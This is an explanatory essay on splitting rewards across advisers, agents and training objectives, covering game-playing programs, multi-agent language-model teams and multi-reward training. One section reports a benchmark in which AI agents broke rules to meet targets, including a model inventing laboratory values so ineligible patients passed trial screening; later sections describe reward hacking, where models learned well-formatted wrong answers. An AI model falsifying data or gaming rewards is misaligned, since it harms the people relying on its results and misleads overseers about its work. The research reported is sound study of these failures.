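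Laroche and colleagues call such a situation an attractor. Breaking ties at random doesn't help, because staying still scores strictly higher than moving towards either goal. Even if the second goal is worth only 0.5, staying still scores 1.35, against 1 for moving towards the better goal. Attractors also occur in mazes. With fruits two moves away in three directions and a wall in the fourth, walking into the wall scores 3 × 0.9² = 2.43, while moving towards a fruit scores 0.9 + 2 × 0.9³ = 2.36. Attractors can't occur if no action is ever worse for any adviser than wasting a turn. Some scheduling problems meet this condition, but a maze may not, because every step towards one fruit may be a step away from another.

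The researchers tested this in Pac-Boy, a game with 75 possible fruit positions and two ghosts that move at random. They gave each fruit position its own adviser. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, Pac-Boy went straight to the centre of the maze and then moved only when a ghost came close. A factor of 0.4 made distant rewards so small that he went for the nearest fruit. This worked very well until the researchers added random noise to the rewards, which kept the advisers from detecting distant fruit.

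Advisers can also assume that the agent will move at random from now on. They then all evaluate the same policy, so the sum of their values is consistent and creates no attractors. But a random walker would probably fall off a narrow bridge, so an agent with these advisers avoids bridges that it could cross safely. In Pac-Boy it rarely finished eating the fruit near the ghosts.

Laroche and colleagues' own method, empathic planning, has each adviser predict the arbiter's choices. They prove that this leads to the optimal policy if every adviser sees the full state of the game. But an adviser for one fruit then needs information about all the others, which the split was meant to avoid. In their Pac-Boy experiments, each adviser saw only Pac-Boy's position and its own fruit, so the proof didn't apply, but the advisers still learned a nearly optimal policy and performed well despite noise.

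### Ms. Pac-Man

The random-future assumption did much better in a larger game. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) split the reward of Ms. Pac-Man. The player eats pellets in a maze and loses a life by touching a ghost. The full game has about 10<sup>77</sup> states. Their program instead learned nearly 1,800 small value functions, each with about a thousand states and for reaching one place on a map. To value a move, it took the function for each object's current position, multiplied it by a weight for that type of object, and added the results.

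| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier program | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Hybrid Reward Architecture | 25,304 | 23,770 |

Part of this advantage came from the designers' knowledge of the game, since they told the program which objects existed and chose the weights by hand. But information about the objects' positions was not enough by itself. A standard undivided learner that received similar information scored only 2,423 and 589, after more than five times as much training.

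An earlier version of the program shows how a weight can change by accident. The designers set the weights to 10 for a pellet and −1,000 for a ghost. The program reached about 10,000 points, but then its scores fell as it learned more. When only a few pellets were left, their combined value was too small to outweigh the ghosts', so Ms. Pac-Man kept away from the ghosts and didn't finish the level. Safety came to matter more at the end of a level because the sum contained fewer pellets, though the designers hadn't decided that it should. They fixed this by rescaling the combined value of everything that scores points to between 0 and 1 and changing the ghost weight to −10.

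A more recent use of divided rewards is to change an agent's behaviour after training. *Strategy Masking* (2025) trains an agent with separate values for particular kinds of behaviour and hides some of them when the agent chooses an action, so a user can switch off an unwanted incentive. Russell and Zimdars's condition suggests this could be a problem, because hiding a component changes the policy, but the remaining values may still estimate future rewards under the old policy.

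### Rewarding each agent for the difference it makes

In these systems a single arbiter chose every action. When many agents act at once, each needs a reward of its own. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer studied a reward that pays agent i

$$D_i = G(\text{all}) - G(\text{all without } i),$$

where G is the total that the designers want to maximise. Nothing agent i does can change the second term. If it alone changes its action, D<sub>i</sub> and G therefore change by exactly the same amount, and it can't raise its own reward by lowering G. This makes G a potential for the agents. In the aquifer, the irrigation office's difference reward would be 16 − (x−4)² − cxy, which includes the interaction and leaves out the city's own shortfall, because the irrigation office can't affect it.

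Giving every agent G as its reward also has this property, which *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) calls being factored. But an agent that receives G can hardly tell whether G rose because of its own action or someone else's. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* reports an experiment in which each of 168 agents repeatedly picked one of seven nights to go out, and a night was worth little if it was empty or overcrowded. After 2,000 rounds, a typical run with the difference reward gave a total of 13.05, the best possible result. With G as everyone's reward, the total was 6.01, because the agents were still learning slowly. When the agents on each night shared its value equally, the total was 3.25 and had been falling.

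These figures fit a formula in which a night with x visitors is worth x·e<sup>−x/6</sup>. This value peaks at 2.2 with six visitors, so the best plan puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. Under equal sharing, one of the 132 could raise its own reward from almost nothing to 0.31 by joining a night with six visitors, although this would lower the total by 0.03. The agents therefore spread out evenly, with about 24 on every night. Under the difference reward, the same move would earn the agent −0.03, so it stays where it is.

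The difference reward also needed less communication here. Calculating G requires the attendance on all seven nights, as *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* notes, but an agent's difference reward depends only on attendance on its own night, because the other nights cancel out. In general, though, working out what G would have been without each agent requires a good model of the system. Designers have some choice in what to subtract from G, because subtracting any quantity that agent i can't affect leaves its incentive intact. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes a version that subtracts the average of G over agent i's possible actions, which gives a clearer signal but is harder to calculate.

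None of these versions removes single-unit traps, since Whiff or Poof would still lose 6 points by being the first to push.

### Letting a network divide the reward

Sometimes the designers can measure the team's reward but have no formula for dividing it. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) describes a method, VDN, that learns the division. A neural network calculates a separate value for each agent's action, and training adjusts these values until their sum predicts the team's total reward. Each agent then takes the action with the highest value for that agent. VDN worked much better than a single central learner or fully independent learners in a range of two-player coordination tasks.

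Acting separately is safe if the agents' own best actions together form the best joint action:

$$\arg\max_{a} Q_{\text{tot}}(a_1,\ldots,a_n) = \big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1,\; \ldots,\; \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n\big).$$

A sum always meets this condition, and so does any function that rises with each Q<sub>i</sub>. QMIX, a 2018 successor to VDN, learns such a function instead of a plain sum. Such a function has the same form as weak separability, with each agent in place of a group of goods. It allows a good meal to be worth more in a warm room, but it can't describe cases where the ranking of one agent's actions depends on what another agent does.

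Whiff and Poof are such a case, and no sum of separate values fits their four outcomes. The best-fitting sum depends on what the agents did during training. If each pushed independently with probability p, they learn to push only if p was above 3/8, the same threshold as when Whiff acted on expectations. QMIX can't fit the four outcomes either, because pushing is better only when the other agent pushes. Its estimates still satisfy the condition, but they are wrong.

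### Many goals in a simulated firm

In these examples, an undivided learner could try to maximise the total. *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2009) simulates managers who can't add their goals together. Their firm has 24 yes-or-no decisions, and each option contributes a random amount between 0 and 1 to every goal. In each of 250 periods, the firm tries reversing one decision and keeps the change only if no goal gets worse. Overall performance is the average over all the goals, which the managers never see.

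In a firm whose decisions don't affect one another, performance was about 0.66 with one goal and 0.58 with two. With eight it stayed at its starting level of 0.5. Simple arithmetic explains this. A change has to improve every one of the G goals, which has a probability of 1/2<sup>G</sup>, and it then raises each goal's contribution by 1/3 on average. Expected performance is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{2^G}.$$

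With eight goals, only about one firm in eleven ever finds a change that it can accept.

Ethiraj and Levinthal then linked the decisions, mostly within four departments, and tried three ways of narrowing the managers' attention. The firm pursued one goal throughout, switched between goals over time, or gave different goals to different departments. With four or eight goals, each method did better than pursuing all the goals at once. With eight goals, dividing them among departments worked best, because every goal then had someone working on it. Each switch caused a sharp drop in performance, because the firm undid some of its progress on the previous goal. Dividing the goals worked less well when the departments' decisions were more closely linked.

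The result depends on the managers' inability to trade one goal off against another. Ethiraj and Levinthal say that the problem would be trivial if managers could combine the goals into one number. In the firm without links, a manager who could average eight goals would reach about 0.56, while one who pursued a single goal would reach only 0.52. Splitting therefore partly compensates for this inability. Ethiraj and Levinthal cite research in psychology and economics to argue that real managers find such comparisons hard. But a manager who refuses even a small loss on any goal is probably an extreme case.

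Research on real companies suggests splitting objectives more selectively. McCombs School of Business' *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial* recommends creating separate units when economic and social value come from different activities that need different skills, and keeping the work together when one activity produces both. It also reports that firms with frequent face-to-face coordination cope better with several goals than firms that coordinate mainly through information technology.

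### From scores to welfare

The designers of these experiments usually make the components add up to the total, so the results show little about omitted values. In the experiment with seven nights, the best plan leaves 132 of the 168 agents on a night that is worth almost nothing. This is fine when the agents are programs, but a welfare objective for people would probably count how benefits are shared, and the experiment's results would not show that the objective G omits this.

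The total score can also be a poor measure of what the designers wanted. Van Seijen and colleagues gave their Ms. Pac-Man program an extra component that recorded any sequence of moves that had cleared a level without losing a life, and replayed it when the level came up again. The program then scored 999,990, the most the game's counter can show, against a human record of 266,330. This worked because the game always started the same way, and the researchers presented the result as exploiting a weakness in the test.

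Learning agents also get many attempts. The Ms. Pac-Man program played 5,000 games to earn the scores in the table, but a city can't repeat its use of an aquifer thousands of times to find out how its offices interact. A program that estimates the value of one pellet outputs the number it has learned, whereas a department might exaggerate, like the sectors with overly optimistic reports that Kornai considered.

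## Experiments with teams of language-model agents

Unlike the Ms. Pac-Man program, a language-model agent can start from written instructions, so a coordinator can describe its sub-objective in a paragraph and add a few lines about what the other agents are doing. To measure how much those extra lines matter, Ilin and Richtárik had agents plan routes for robots that share a floor. They chose routing because they could calculate the best possible plan exactly, which let them tell how far a team's plan fell short of it and why.

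### Nine robots and three agents

Nine robots have 48 time steps, or ticks, to cross a 16 × 16 grid with walls. At each tick a robot moves one cell or waits. Two robots collide if they occupy the same cell at the same tick or swap cells. The overall objective is a loss, so lower is better:

$$F(x) = \sum_i c_i(x_i) + 100\sum_{i<j} C_{ij}(x_i,x_j).$$

Here x is the list of all nine routes, and c<sub>i</sub> is the tick at which robot i reaches its goal, or 148 plus its remaining distance if it never does. C<sub>ij</sub> is the number of collisions between robots i and j.

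Three agents plan for three robots each. All of them run on GPT-OSS-120B, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. If I<sub>b</sub> is the set of robots that agent b controls and u is a set of routes for them, its local objective is

$$L_b(u) = \sum_{i\in I_b} c_i(u_i) + 100\sum_{i<j;\; i,j\in I_b} C_{ij}(u_i,u_j).$$

This covers arrival times and collisions among the agent's own robots. Collisions between different agents' robots appear in no local objective, and the correction puts them back:

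$$\hat R_b(u;x) = 100\sum_{i\in I_b,\; j\notin I_b}\big[C_{ij}(u_i,x_j) - C_{ij}(x_i,x_j)\big].$$

The correction is the change in the penalty for hitting other agents' robots, assuming those robots keep their current routes. It includes only pairs of robots that the coordinator's checks have already found colliding, so it is incomplete at first.

Suppose robots A and B belong to different agents and both can reach their goals in two ticks, but would collide on the way. If both set off at once, F is 104. If B waits for one tick, F is 5. Waiting makes the local objective of B's agent one point worse, but the correction removes the 100-point collision penalty, so the agent's corrected objective improves by 99, the same as F. A complete correction always matches the change in F in this way, as a difference reward does.

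A program, not the agents, uses these formulas to score answers. The agents' prompts show the known collisions and the routes of the other robots involved. In each round, every agent gives up to three answers while the rest of the plan stays fixed. The coordinator then computes F for each agent's best answer and accepts the one that lowers F most.

### With and without the correction

Ilin and Richtárik ran each arrangement 20 times on each of two maps, or 10 times if the arrangement had no corrections. A run is safe if its final plan delivers every robot without a collision. The gap is how far the final F is above its lowest possible value, which is 144 on the first map and 147 on the second.

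| Arrangement | Safe runs | Mean gap, maps 1 and 2 | Mean search time in seconds, maps 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team, one proposal accepted per round | 40 of 40 | 5.9, 7.2 | 481, 482 |
| Team, best checked combination accepted | 40 of 40 | 5.4, 12.8 | 340, 310 |
| Team, all proposals merged unchecked | 39 of 40 | 5.0, 10.1 | 601, 424 |
| Team without corrections | 2 of 20 | 313.1, 181.4 | 326, 178 |
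| Single agent | 39 of 40 | 12.0, 19.5 | 613, 538 |
| Three single agents in parallel | 37 of 40 | 18.9, 21.6 | 326, 326 |

On the first map, the uncorrected agents solved their own parts well. Every run delivered all nine robots, but the final plans had between one and five collisions, all between robots of different agents. Without the collision penalties, the mean gap would have been only 3.1. In six of the ten runs, each agent soon had its robots taking shortest routes without hitting one another. No agent could then improve its part by its own measure, so the plan stopped changing and the collisions between agents remained. The same happened in seven of the ten runs on the second map.

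In these runs, the coordinator still checked every proposal against F and could reject it, but a rejection gave the agent no information about what to look for instead. In one corrected run, by contrast, an agent learned that its robot was swapping cells with another agent's robot at tick 11. The agent found another shortest route with the same arrival time, and F fell from 244 to the optimum of 144. Both routes scored the same on the agent's local objective.

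The comparison doesn't separate incentives from information, however. Agents without corrections weren't penalised for hitting outside robots, but they also couldn't see those robots. Some of them might have avoided the collisions if the prompt had shown the other robots' routes, with the scoring unchanged.

### The rate of progress and the error floor

Ilin and Richtárik also prove a bound on the gap, Δ, that remains after K rounds. On average,

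$$\Delta_K \le (1-\alpha)^K\Delta_0 + \frac{B}{\alpha}\big[1-(1-\alpha)^K\big], \qquad \alpha = \frac{\mu q}{\kappa}.$$

The rate α depends on the task, the agents and the coordinator. The task determines μ. The best improvements that each agent could make while the others stayed fixed must add up to at least μ times the remaining gap. A single-unit trap would make μ zero, so the theorem excludes tasks that have one. The agents determine q, the share of the available improvement that they find in one round of private search. The coordinator reduces the rate by a factor of κ because it discards some improvements. It sorts the agents into κ groups so that no two agents in a group affect the same term of F, and accepts only the best group's proposals. A separable task needs only one group, but in the routing task any two agents' robots might collide, so each agent is its own group and κ is 3.

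On the first map, μ was 0.43 and q averaged about 0.66, which gives an α of roughly 0.09. The bound guarantees that the gap shrinks by about a tenth each round, apart from the effect of correction errors.

Those errors enter through B. Let δ* be the largest error in an agent's correction at the change that would really be best, and δ<sup>U</sup> the expected error at the change it actually proposes. If q is the same for all agents, the part of the bound that never goes away is

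$$\frac{B}{\alpha} = \frac{1}{\mu}\sum_b\Big(\delta_b^* + \frac{\delta_b^U}{q}\Big).$$

Longer private search can raise q to at most 1, and even then the sum of the errors divided by μ remains. An agent that searches for longer gets better at finding the options that its mistaken score ranks highest, so reducing the remaining error requires a more accurate correction.

In the routing runs, the correction was accurate for the best change in every case. For the changes that agents proposed, its error averaged about 100 points in the first round, the penalty for one collision that the checks had not yet found. The error fell to a few points within six or seven rounds as the checks found more pairs. The bound held in every round of every run with a checked merge, but with κ = 3 it ended at 30 to 60 times the observed gap, so it predicts the result poorly.

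A synthetic task shows the floor more clearly. Six programs each set eight yes-or-no variables, and neighbouring programs pay a small penalty when their answers differ. Three of the six have a private target in which every answer is wrong. The search starts from these wrong answers, so the three programs are already at their private optimum and propose no changes. Without corrections, none of 2,000 runs reached the best solution, and the gap fell from 58.6 to 31 before stalling. With exact corrections, all 2,000 runs reached it, whether the programs took 1 private step per round or 128.

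Ilin and Richtárik then added an error of fixed size and random sign to every coefficient in the corrections. Errors below about 0.6 made no difference, because they never changed which answer scored best. An error of 1 left a gap of 3.08, and an error of 2 left a gap of 30, almost as large as with no correction. Increasing the private search from 8 steps to 32 hardly changed these gaps.

Corrections also take time to obtain. In a test with a database program, the correction was a table of how many records each query visited. The program could count the records in advance or learn the numbers from queries it had already run. Learning took 0.65 times as long as counting when a few slow-to-query groups of records kept recurring, but 1.64 times as long when slow groups were common and rarely recurred. A coordinator may therefore be better off studying the interactions first if each one matters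 only once.

### Merging the agents' work

Accepting one proposal per round is safe but discards useful proposals. On the first map, 79 of the 121 rounds that made progress had at least one discarded proposal that would also have lowered F. A second version of the coordinator tries every combination of the three proposals, at most seven, and accepts the best. This shortened the search by about 30 per cent, and the median final plan was about as good. On the second map, however, six runs stopped short of the target, compared with one under the original rule. In each of those six runs, some agent could still have improved its routes, but it either found no improvement or kept proposing changes that would cause a collision with a robot missing from its correction.

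Merging everything without checking did not save significant time. The plan got worse in 32 of 185 rounds on the first map and in 37 of 148 on the second, and one final plan still had a collision. Skipping the check therefore does not seem worthwhile, at least when checking takes as little effort as it did here.

The best combination sometimes includes proposals that conflict. In the first round, most agents still have robots to deliver, and delivering one is worth more than avoiding a collision, so more than half of the accepted combinations contained a conflicting pair. After that round, the plans had two or three collisions on average, which the agents removed later. Once a plan was safe, usually at most one agent could still improve its part.

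With 30 agents, there are more than a billion combinations of proposals. But if proposals interact only in pairs, the coordinator can calculate the loss of any combination from 465 checks, one for each proposal and one for each pair.

### When a team beats a single agent

The single agent in the table sees all nine robots and changes one route per answer. It nearly always found a safe plan, but the team's plans were better. The team's mean gap was clearly smaller on the first map. On the second, a few bad single-agent runs make the means hard to compare, but the team's median gap was clearly smaller. Three single agents working in parallel were faster than the team that accepted one proposal per round, but produced worse plans. On the first map, the team cost $0.23 per run and the single agent cost $0.16.

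Ilin and Richtárik also stacked the two maps as floors of one building, with 18 robots and no contact between floors. The median search took 1,200 seconds for the single agent and 595 seconds for a team of six. The team's results came from combining its recorded runs on the separate maps, which is valid because the floors don't interact. But this gave the team a correct division of the task from the start, while the single agent had to handle both floors in one prompt.

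The design of the single agent mattered more than any of this. With an earlier prompt, a single agent that rewrote all nine routes in every answer found a safe plan in one of ten runs, while a single agent that used the same model but changed one route at a time succeeded in nine. The team succeeded in all ten runs with that prompt, so comparing it with the first design would have made teamwork look almost indispensable.

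In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and gave teams and single agents the same computing budget. Across all tasks and teams, the average effect of using a team was −0.3 per cent, but the effect varied widely. In financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator raised the success rate from 35 to 63 per cent. In a Minecraft planning task, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, and a team of agents working independently lowered the success rate from 57 to 17 per cent.

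The transcripts suggest why. One agent can study a company's regulatory filings while another reads the news. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the wall. The team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the crafting job was needed, and the agents' messages to each other used up the budget.

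These results seem to conflict with the routing experiment, where a team did better on a planning task with strong interactions. I think the type of interaction explains much of the difference. A routing agent can write complete routes for its robots and fix collisions later, but an agent can't craft a wall until the materials are in place. The routing team also had an exact check of the overall objective and a larger budget (47 answers per run on the first map, compared with the single agent's 28). The extra budget can't be the whole explanation, because three parallel single agents didn't match the team's plans.

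Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of a set of tasks. This threshold is at best a rough guide. On a set of office tasks, a single agent succeeded 63 per cent of the time, but a team whose members talked to each other directly succeeded 66 per cent of the time. The statistical model behind the estimate explains little more than a third of the variation in results not used to fit it. The paper also reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centrally coordinated ones 4.4 times, but those figures come from an analysis of the transcripts. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

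Other researchers have also found that adding agents does not consistently help. Li (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, increased the number of identical agents working on a problem in turn. The best number depended on the task, and the model had to be fairly capable before a team helped at all. Li attributes the losses in performance to coordination and not merely to long prompts. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) notes that published studies disagree about whether ten agents help. It proposes running a small pilot to estimate how many of them contribute independent evidence, since agents that all make the same mistake add little to what one agent provides.

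*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes a study by Cemri and colleagues, who collected 1,642 transcripts from seven multi-agent systems and identified 14 kinds of failure. These failures come from how people specify the task and the agents' roles, from agents working at cross purposes, or from poor checking of the result. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) summarises what appears to be an earlier version of the study, with 150 tasks and expert annotators. Clearer roles and better orchestration were not enough to fix the problems. A catalogue of failures can't show how often a single agent would have failed on the same tasks.

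According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone wouldn't prevent failures, because capable individuals can still fail in a badly designed organisation. Kim and colleagues cite research by Gao and colleagues in which the advantage of teams shrank as models improved, and the strongest models working alone often beat teams. The two findings are compatible, since a better model may do little for a badly organised team but still make the team unnecessary.

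### Agents with a narrow performance target

In all these experiments the agents' mistakes lost them points in a game or a test. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) studied what a single agent does when it can only reach its target by breaking a rule. They wrote 40 scenarios, each with a role, a set of legal, ethical or safety rules, and a performance target. Each scenario has two versions, one in which the agent is ordered to reach the target and one in which it only learns that a great deal depends on reaching it.

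In one scenario, the agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and has to invite at least 50 eligible people a day. Its database contains 55 patients, but 25 of them have a laboratory value of 10.5, just above the limit of 10. The model MiniMax-M2.7 treated these values as probable data entry errors and replaced them with invented ones, so all 25 patients passed the screening.

Of the 12 models in the study, Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules in 80 runs. GPT-5.5 broke them in 21.2 per cent of its runs, GPT-OSS-120B, the model in the routing teams, in 36.2 per cent, and Grok 4.20 in 62.8 per cent. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-120B to judge its own actions afterwards, it rated 26 of its 29 violations as unethical, so ignorance of the rules explains few of them.

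Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes an optimiser that gives weight only to its proxy. Language-model agents are different, because their training and instructions can both give weight to things the target leaves out. In these scenarios the rules were in the prompt but not in the target, and their influence varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 4.7 had a perfect record, but 40 scenarios are too few to rule out a failure rate of up to about 9 per cent in scenarios of this kind.

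The wording of the task also matters, but not in a consistent direction. GPT-OSS-120B broke the rules in 45 per cent of runs when the prompt ordered it to reach the target and in 27.5 per cent when it didn't. The rates for GPT-5.5 were 17.5 and 25 per cent. Models manipulated the data in 66.7 per cent of runs when they were preparing results for a journal, and in 4.5 per cent of runs in a very similar task where the results were for a grant renewal.

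Other language models scored these runs without human verification, and the scenarios are stress tests, so the percentages do not estimate how often deployed agents misbehave. Each scenario also has only one agent. In a divided system, the invented laboratory values would go to the agent that analyses the trial, and that agent's checks might find nothing wrong with them.

A coordinator can't assume that replacing a unit with a newer model will reduce violations. Li and colleagues ran the same scenarios on the predecessors of nine models, and the newer model had a lower violation rate in five families and a higher one in four. Many of the differences were small enough to be chance. The clearest were increases, from 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.1 to 21.2 per cent for GPT-5.5, and from 40 per cent for Grok 4.1 to 62.8 per cent for Grok 4.20.

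## Experiments with one model trained on several rewards

The language models that broke rules to reach a target differed mainly in how much weight they gave to things outside the target. Training sets part of that weight. Developers increasingly train a model on several rewards at once, because one score rarely covers everything that makes an answer good. For example, a program can check whether the answer to a maths problem is right, but not whether a reader could follow the working. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) scored maths answers on accuracy, format and length, and answers based on retrieved documents on correctness and citations. They had another model rate open-ended answers for helpfulness, correctness and coherence.

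### From several scores to one

Training has to make each answer either more or less likely, so it needs a single number per answer. Combining several scores into one number is called scalarisation. The usual method is a weighted sum,

$$R = \sum_k w_k r_k,$$

where r<sub>k</sub> is the score on dimension k and w<sub>k</sub> is its weight. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a common way of training on R. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often eight, and answer i gets the advantage

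$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}.$$

Training then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others.

With three yes-or-no scores and equal weights, a correct answer that is badly formatted and too long gets the same total, 1, as a wrong answer that is well formatted and too long. The eight possible combinations of scores produce only four totals. Weights of 4, 2 and 1, with the 4 for correctness, would give every combination its own total. But they would also rank a correct answer that is badly formatted and too long above a wrong answer that is well formatted and short enough, so the developer would have to be sure of that order.

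### What a weighted sum can miss

Suppose a model answers medical questions and can trade usefulness, u, against caution, v, along the curve √u + √v = 4, which includes the points (16, 0), (9, 1), (4, 4), (1, 9) and (0, 16). In a weighted sum of u and v whose weights add up to 1, the balanced answer (4, 4) always scores 4, while at least one of the extremes scores 8 or more. Maximising the sum always selects an extreme over every point in between, whatever the weights. If W is √(uv), so that a useful but reckless answer is worth nothing, then W is 4 for the balanced answer and 0 for either extreme.

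This happens because the curve bends inwards. On a curve that bends outwards, like the frontier of the website that traded revenue against diversity, every point is best for some set of weights. Peter Vamplew and colleagues pointed out this limitation for reinforcement learning in 2008. The limitation matters less if W depends only on average scores. A model that chooses between the two extremes with equal probability averages 8 on both, which beats 4 and 4, but each patient would still get either a reckless answer or a useless one.

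A developer who knows that W is √(uv) can train on √(uv), which is also a single number. The example therefore counts against weighted sums but does not show whether a single number is enough.

### Whether one number is enough

In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton defended using a single reward. They proposed that maximising it in a rich environment could produce intelligence and all its associated abilities. A squirrel that only tries to stay fed has to recognise nuts, crack them, remember where it buried them and keep other squirrels from stealing them, so it doesn't need a separate reward for memory. They also noted that one reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives or a dislike of risk.

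Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022) that animals have several drives, and that an agent with separate values for each objective can adapt quickly when priorities change, whereas one that has learned only the total may have to start again. They also argued that a powerful agent maximising one number could seriously harm anything the number undervalues. They would therefore advise against building general AI this way even if Silver and his co-authors were right about what it could achieve.

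The two papers partly address different questions. A single reward may well be enough to make an agent capable, and an agent that maximised W would by definition do what was best. But developers can't write W down, so they need to be able to see and change how the agent trades one value against another, which is easier when the values are separate.

Keeping scores apart can also help a model learn. Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, build on a position paper by their co-author Andrew Rabinovich, who calls a single reward an informational bottleneck on tasks with several dimensions. In their example, two attempts at a simulated science experiment both score 0.4. The agent fails to collect the materials in the first attempt, and collects them but misreads the results in the second. GRPO gives both attempts the same advantage and applies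 it to every step, so the agent gets no signal that it collected the materials correctly only in the second.

### Five steps of training

Yuan and colleagues found that a model can go wrong even when each score measures something worth having. This differs from Goodhart's law, which concerns proxies that diverge from the real aim. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on 10,000 maths problems. Each response could earn up to 1 point each for accuracy, format and length. The format point required a block of reasoning followed by a block containing the answer. Any response of up to 2,800 tokens, the word fragments in which these models write, earned the full length point.

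Between training steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together therefore rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2, as the model started to write short, neatly formatted answers that were wrong.

Recovery then gets harder, because GRPO can learn about accuracy only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If every problem were equally hard, about 9 per cent of groups of eight would have no correct answer at an accuracy of 0.258, and 47 per cent would have none at an accuracy of 0.090.

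Yuan and colleagues compared fixed equal weights with their method, which changes the weights during training, and an older method that favours whichever scores have recently improved most. The table gives averages over three sets of competition problems, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
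| Fixed equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| More weight on improving scores | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 |
| Yuan and colleagues' adaptive weights | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

If W is the average of the three scores, fixed weights scored almost nine points higher than the new method, and the model improved between steps 35 and 40. If W is accuracy, the new method scored 23 points higher, and training with fixed weights left the model less accurate than it was before training. Accuracy is probably the better choice for W here, because hardly anyone wants a well-formatted wrong answer, but that is a judgement that can't be derived from the scores.

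Training with fixed weights also failed to reach the highest possible weighted total. The model trained with more weight on improving scores did better on all three, so its total was higher even under the fixed weights. This supports Yuan and colleagues' claim that easy rewards can trap a model, whether or not the fixed weights were the right ones.

The same problem appeared in a Llama model trained to give long answers with citations. With fixed weights, its citation score on one set of questions rose from 38.87 to 71.71, while correctness fell from 21.67 to 14.83. In a similar task, the answer to one question was Rob Davies, according to a retrieved document. The model cited the document and fluently described the Department of Trade and Industry, but never mentioned Davies. On open-ended questions, where helpfulness, correctness and coherence tend to rise together, fixed weights worked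 almost as well as adaptive ones (78.92 against 79.50 for Qwen3-4B).

There are several reasons for caution about the size of the effect. On DeepSeek-Math-7B, adaptive weights did better by only 2.7 points on accuracy and 0.5 on the average. Under PPO, an older training method, Qwen3-4B's accuracy with fixed weights ended at 54.34, close to where it started, although the model also learned much less about format. Most of the figures come from single training runs.

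### Why the easier reward wins

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. In their model, the main reward is for a correct answer and the secondary reward is for, say, a short one. The AI can fail completely, take a shortcut or make a serious attempt. The shortcut always produces a short answer, which is correct with probability η. A serious attempt produces a short, correct answer with the same probability η. Otherwise, it produces a long, correct answer with probability ρ and earns neither reward with probability 1 − ρ.

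Let f be the rule that turns the two rewards into one, with the main reward written first. Li and colleagues call f symmetric if swapping the rewards makes no difference, so f(1, 0) = f(0, 1). The shortcut then earns more than the serious attempt by an average of

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big[f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big].$$

This is positive whenever η and ρ are below 1 and one success is rewarded more than none. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, a serious attempt is correct 91 per cent of the time and the shortcut 10 per cent. But if f adds the rewards, the shortcut's average reward is 1.1 and the serious attempt's is 1.01, so maximising the reward means choosing the shortcut and losing 81 percentage points of accuracy.

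Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average update eventually makes the AI take the shortcut every time, whatever it did at the start. Their proof relies on an answer's advantage never falling when its own reward rises. The shortcut's reward is at least as high as a serious attempt's in every matched case, so its average advantage is higher. In one calculation, the AI initially made serious attempts 45 per cent of the time and took the shortcut 5 per cent of the time. GRPO first made serious attempts more common, then shifted the AI towards the shortcut, which it took 99 per cent of the time after about 10,000 updates.

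If W gives weight w<sub>P</sub> to correctness and w<sub>A</sub> to brevity, the serious attempt is better than the shortcut only if ρw<sub>P</sub> is greater than w<sub>A</sub>, so the theorem does not prove that the shortcut is bad. Somebody who valued the two equally would prefer the shortcut, just as somebody who valued Yuan and colleagues' three scores equally would prefer their fixed-weight model to the adaptive one.

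The outcome it predicts can also take a very long time to appear. When short answers are often correct, η is close to 1 and the shortcut's advantage almost disappears. In one calculation with η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, the AI needed a million updates to settle on the shortcut, far more than these models get in training.

### Crediting brevity only in correct answers

Li and colleagues then tested the prediction on language models. In one experiment, a maths answer earned the main reward if it was correct and the secondary reward if it was shorter than 200 tokens. These are the results for Qwen3-4B.

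| Training reward | Problems solved within four attempts | Mean length in tokens | Answers both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.076 | 497 | 0.003 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 |
| Equal weights | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 |
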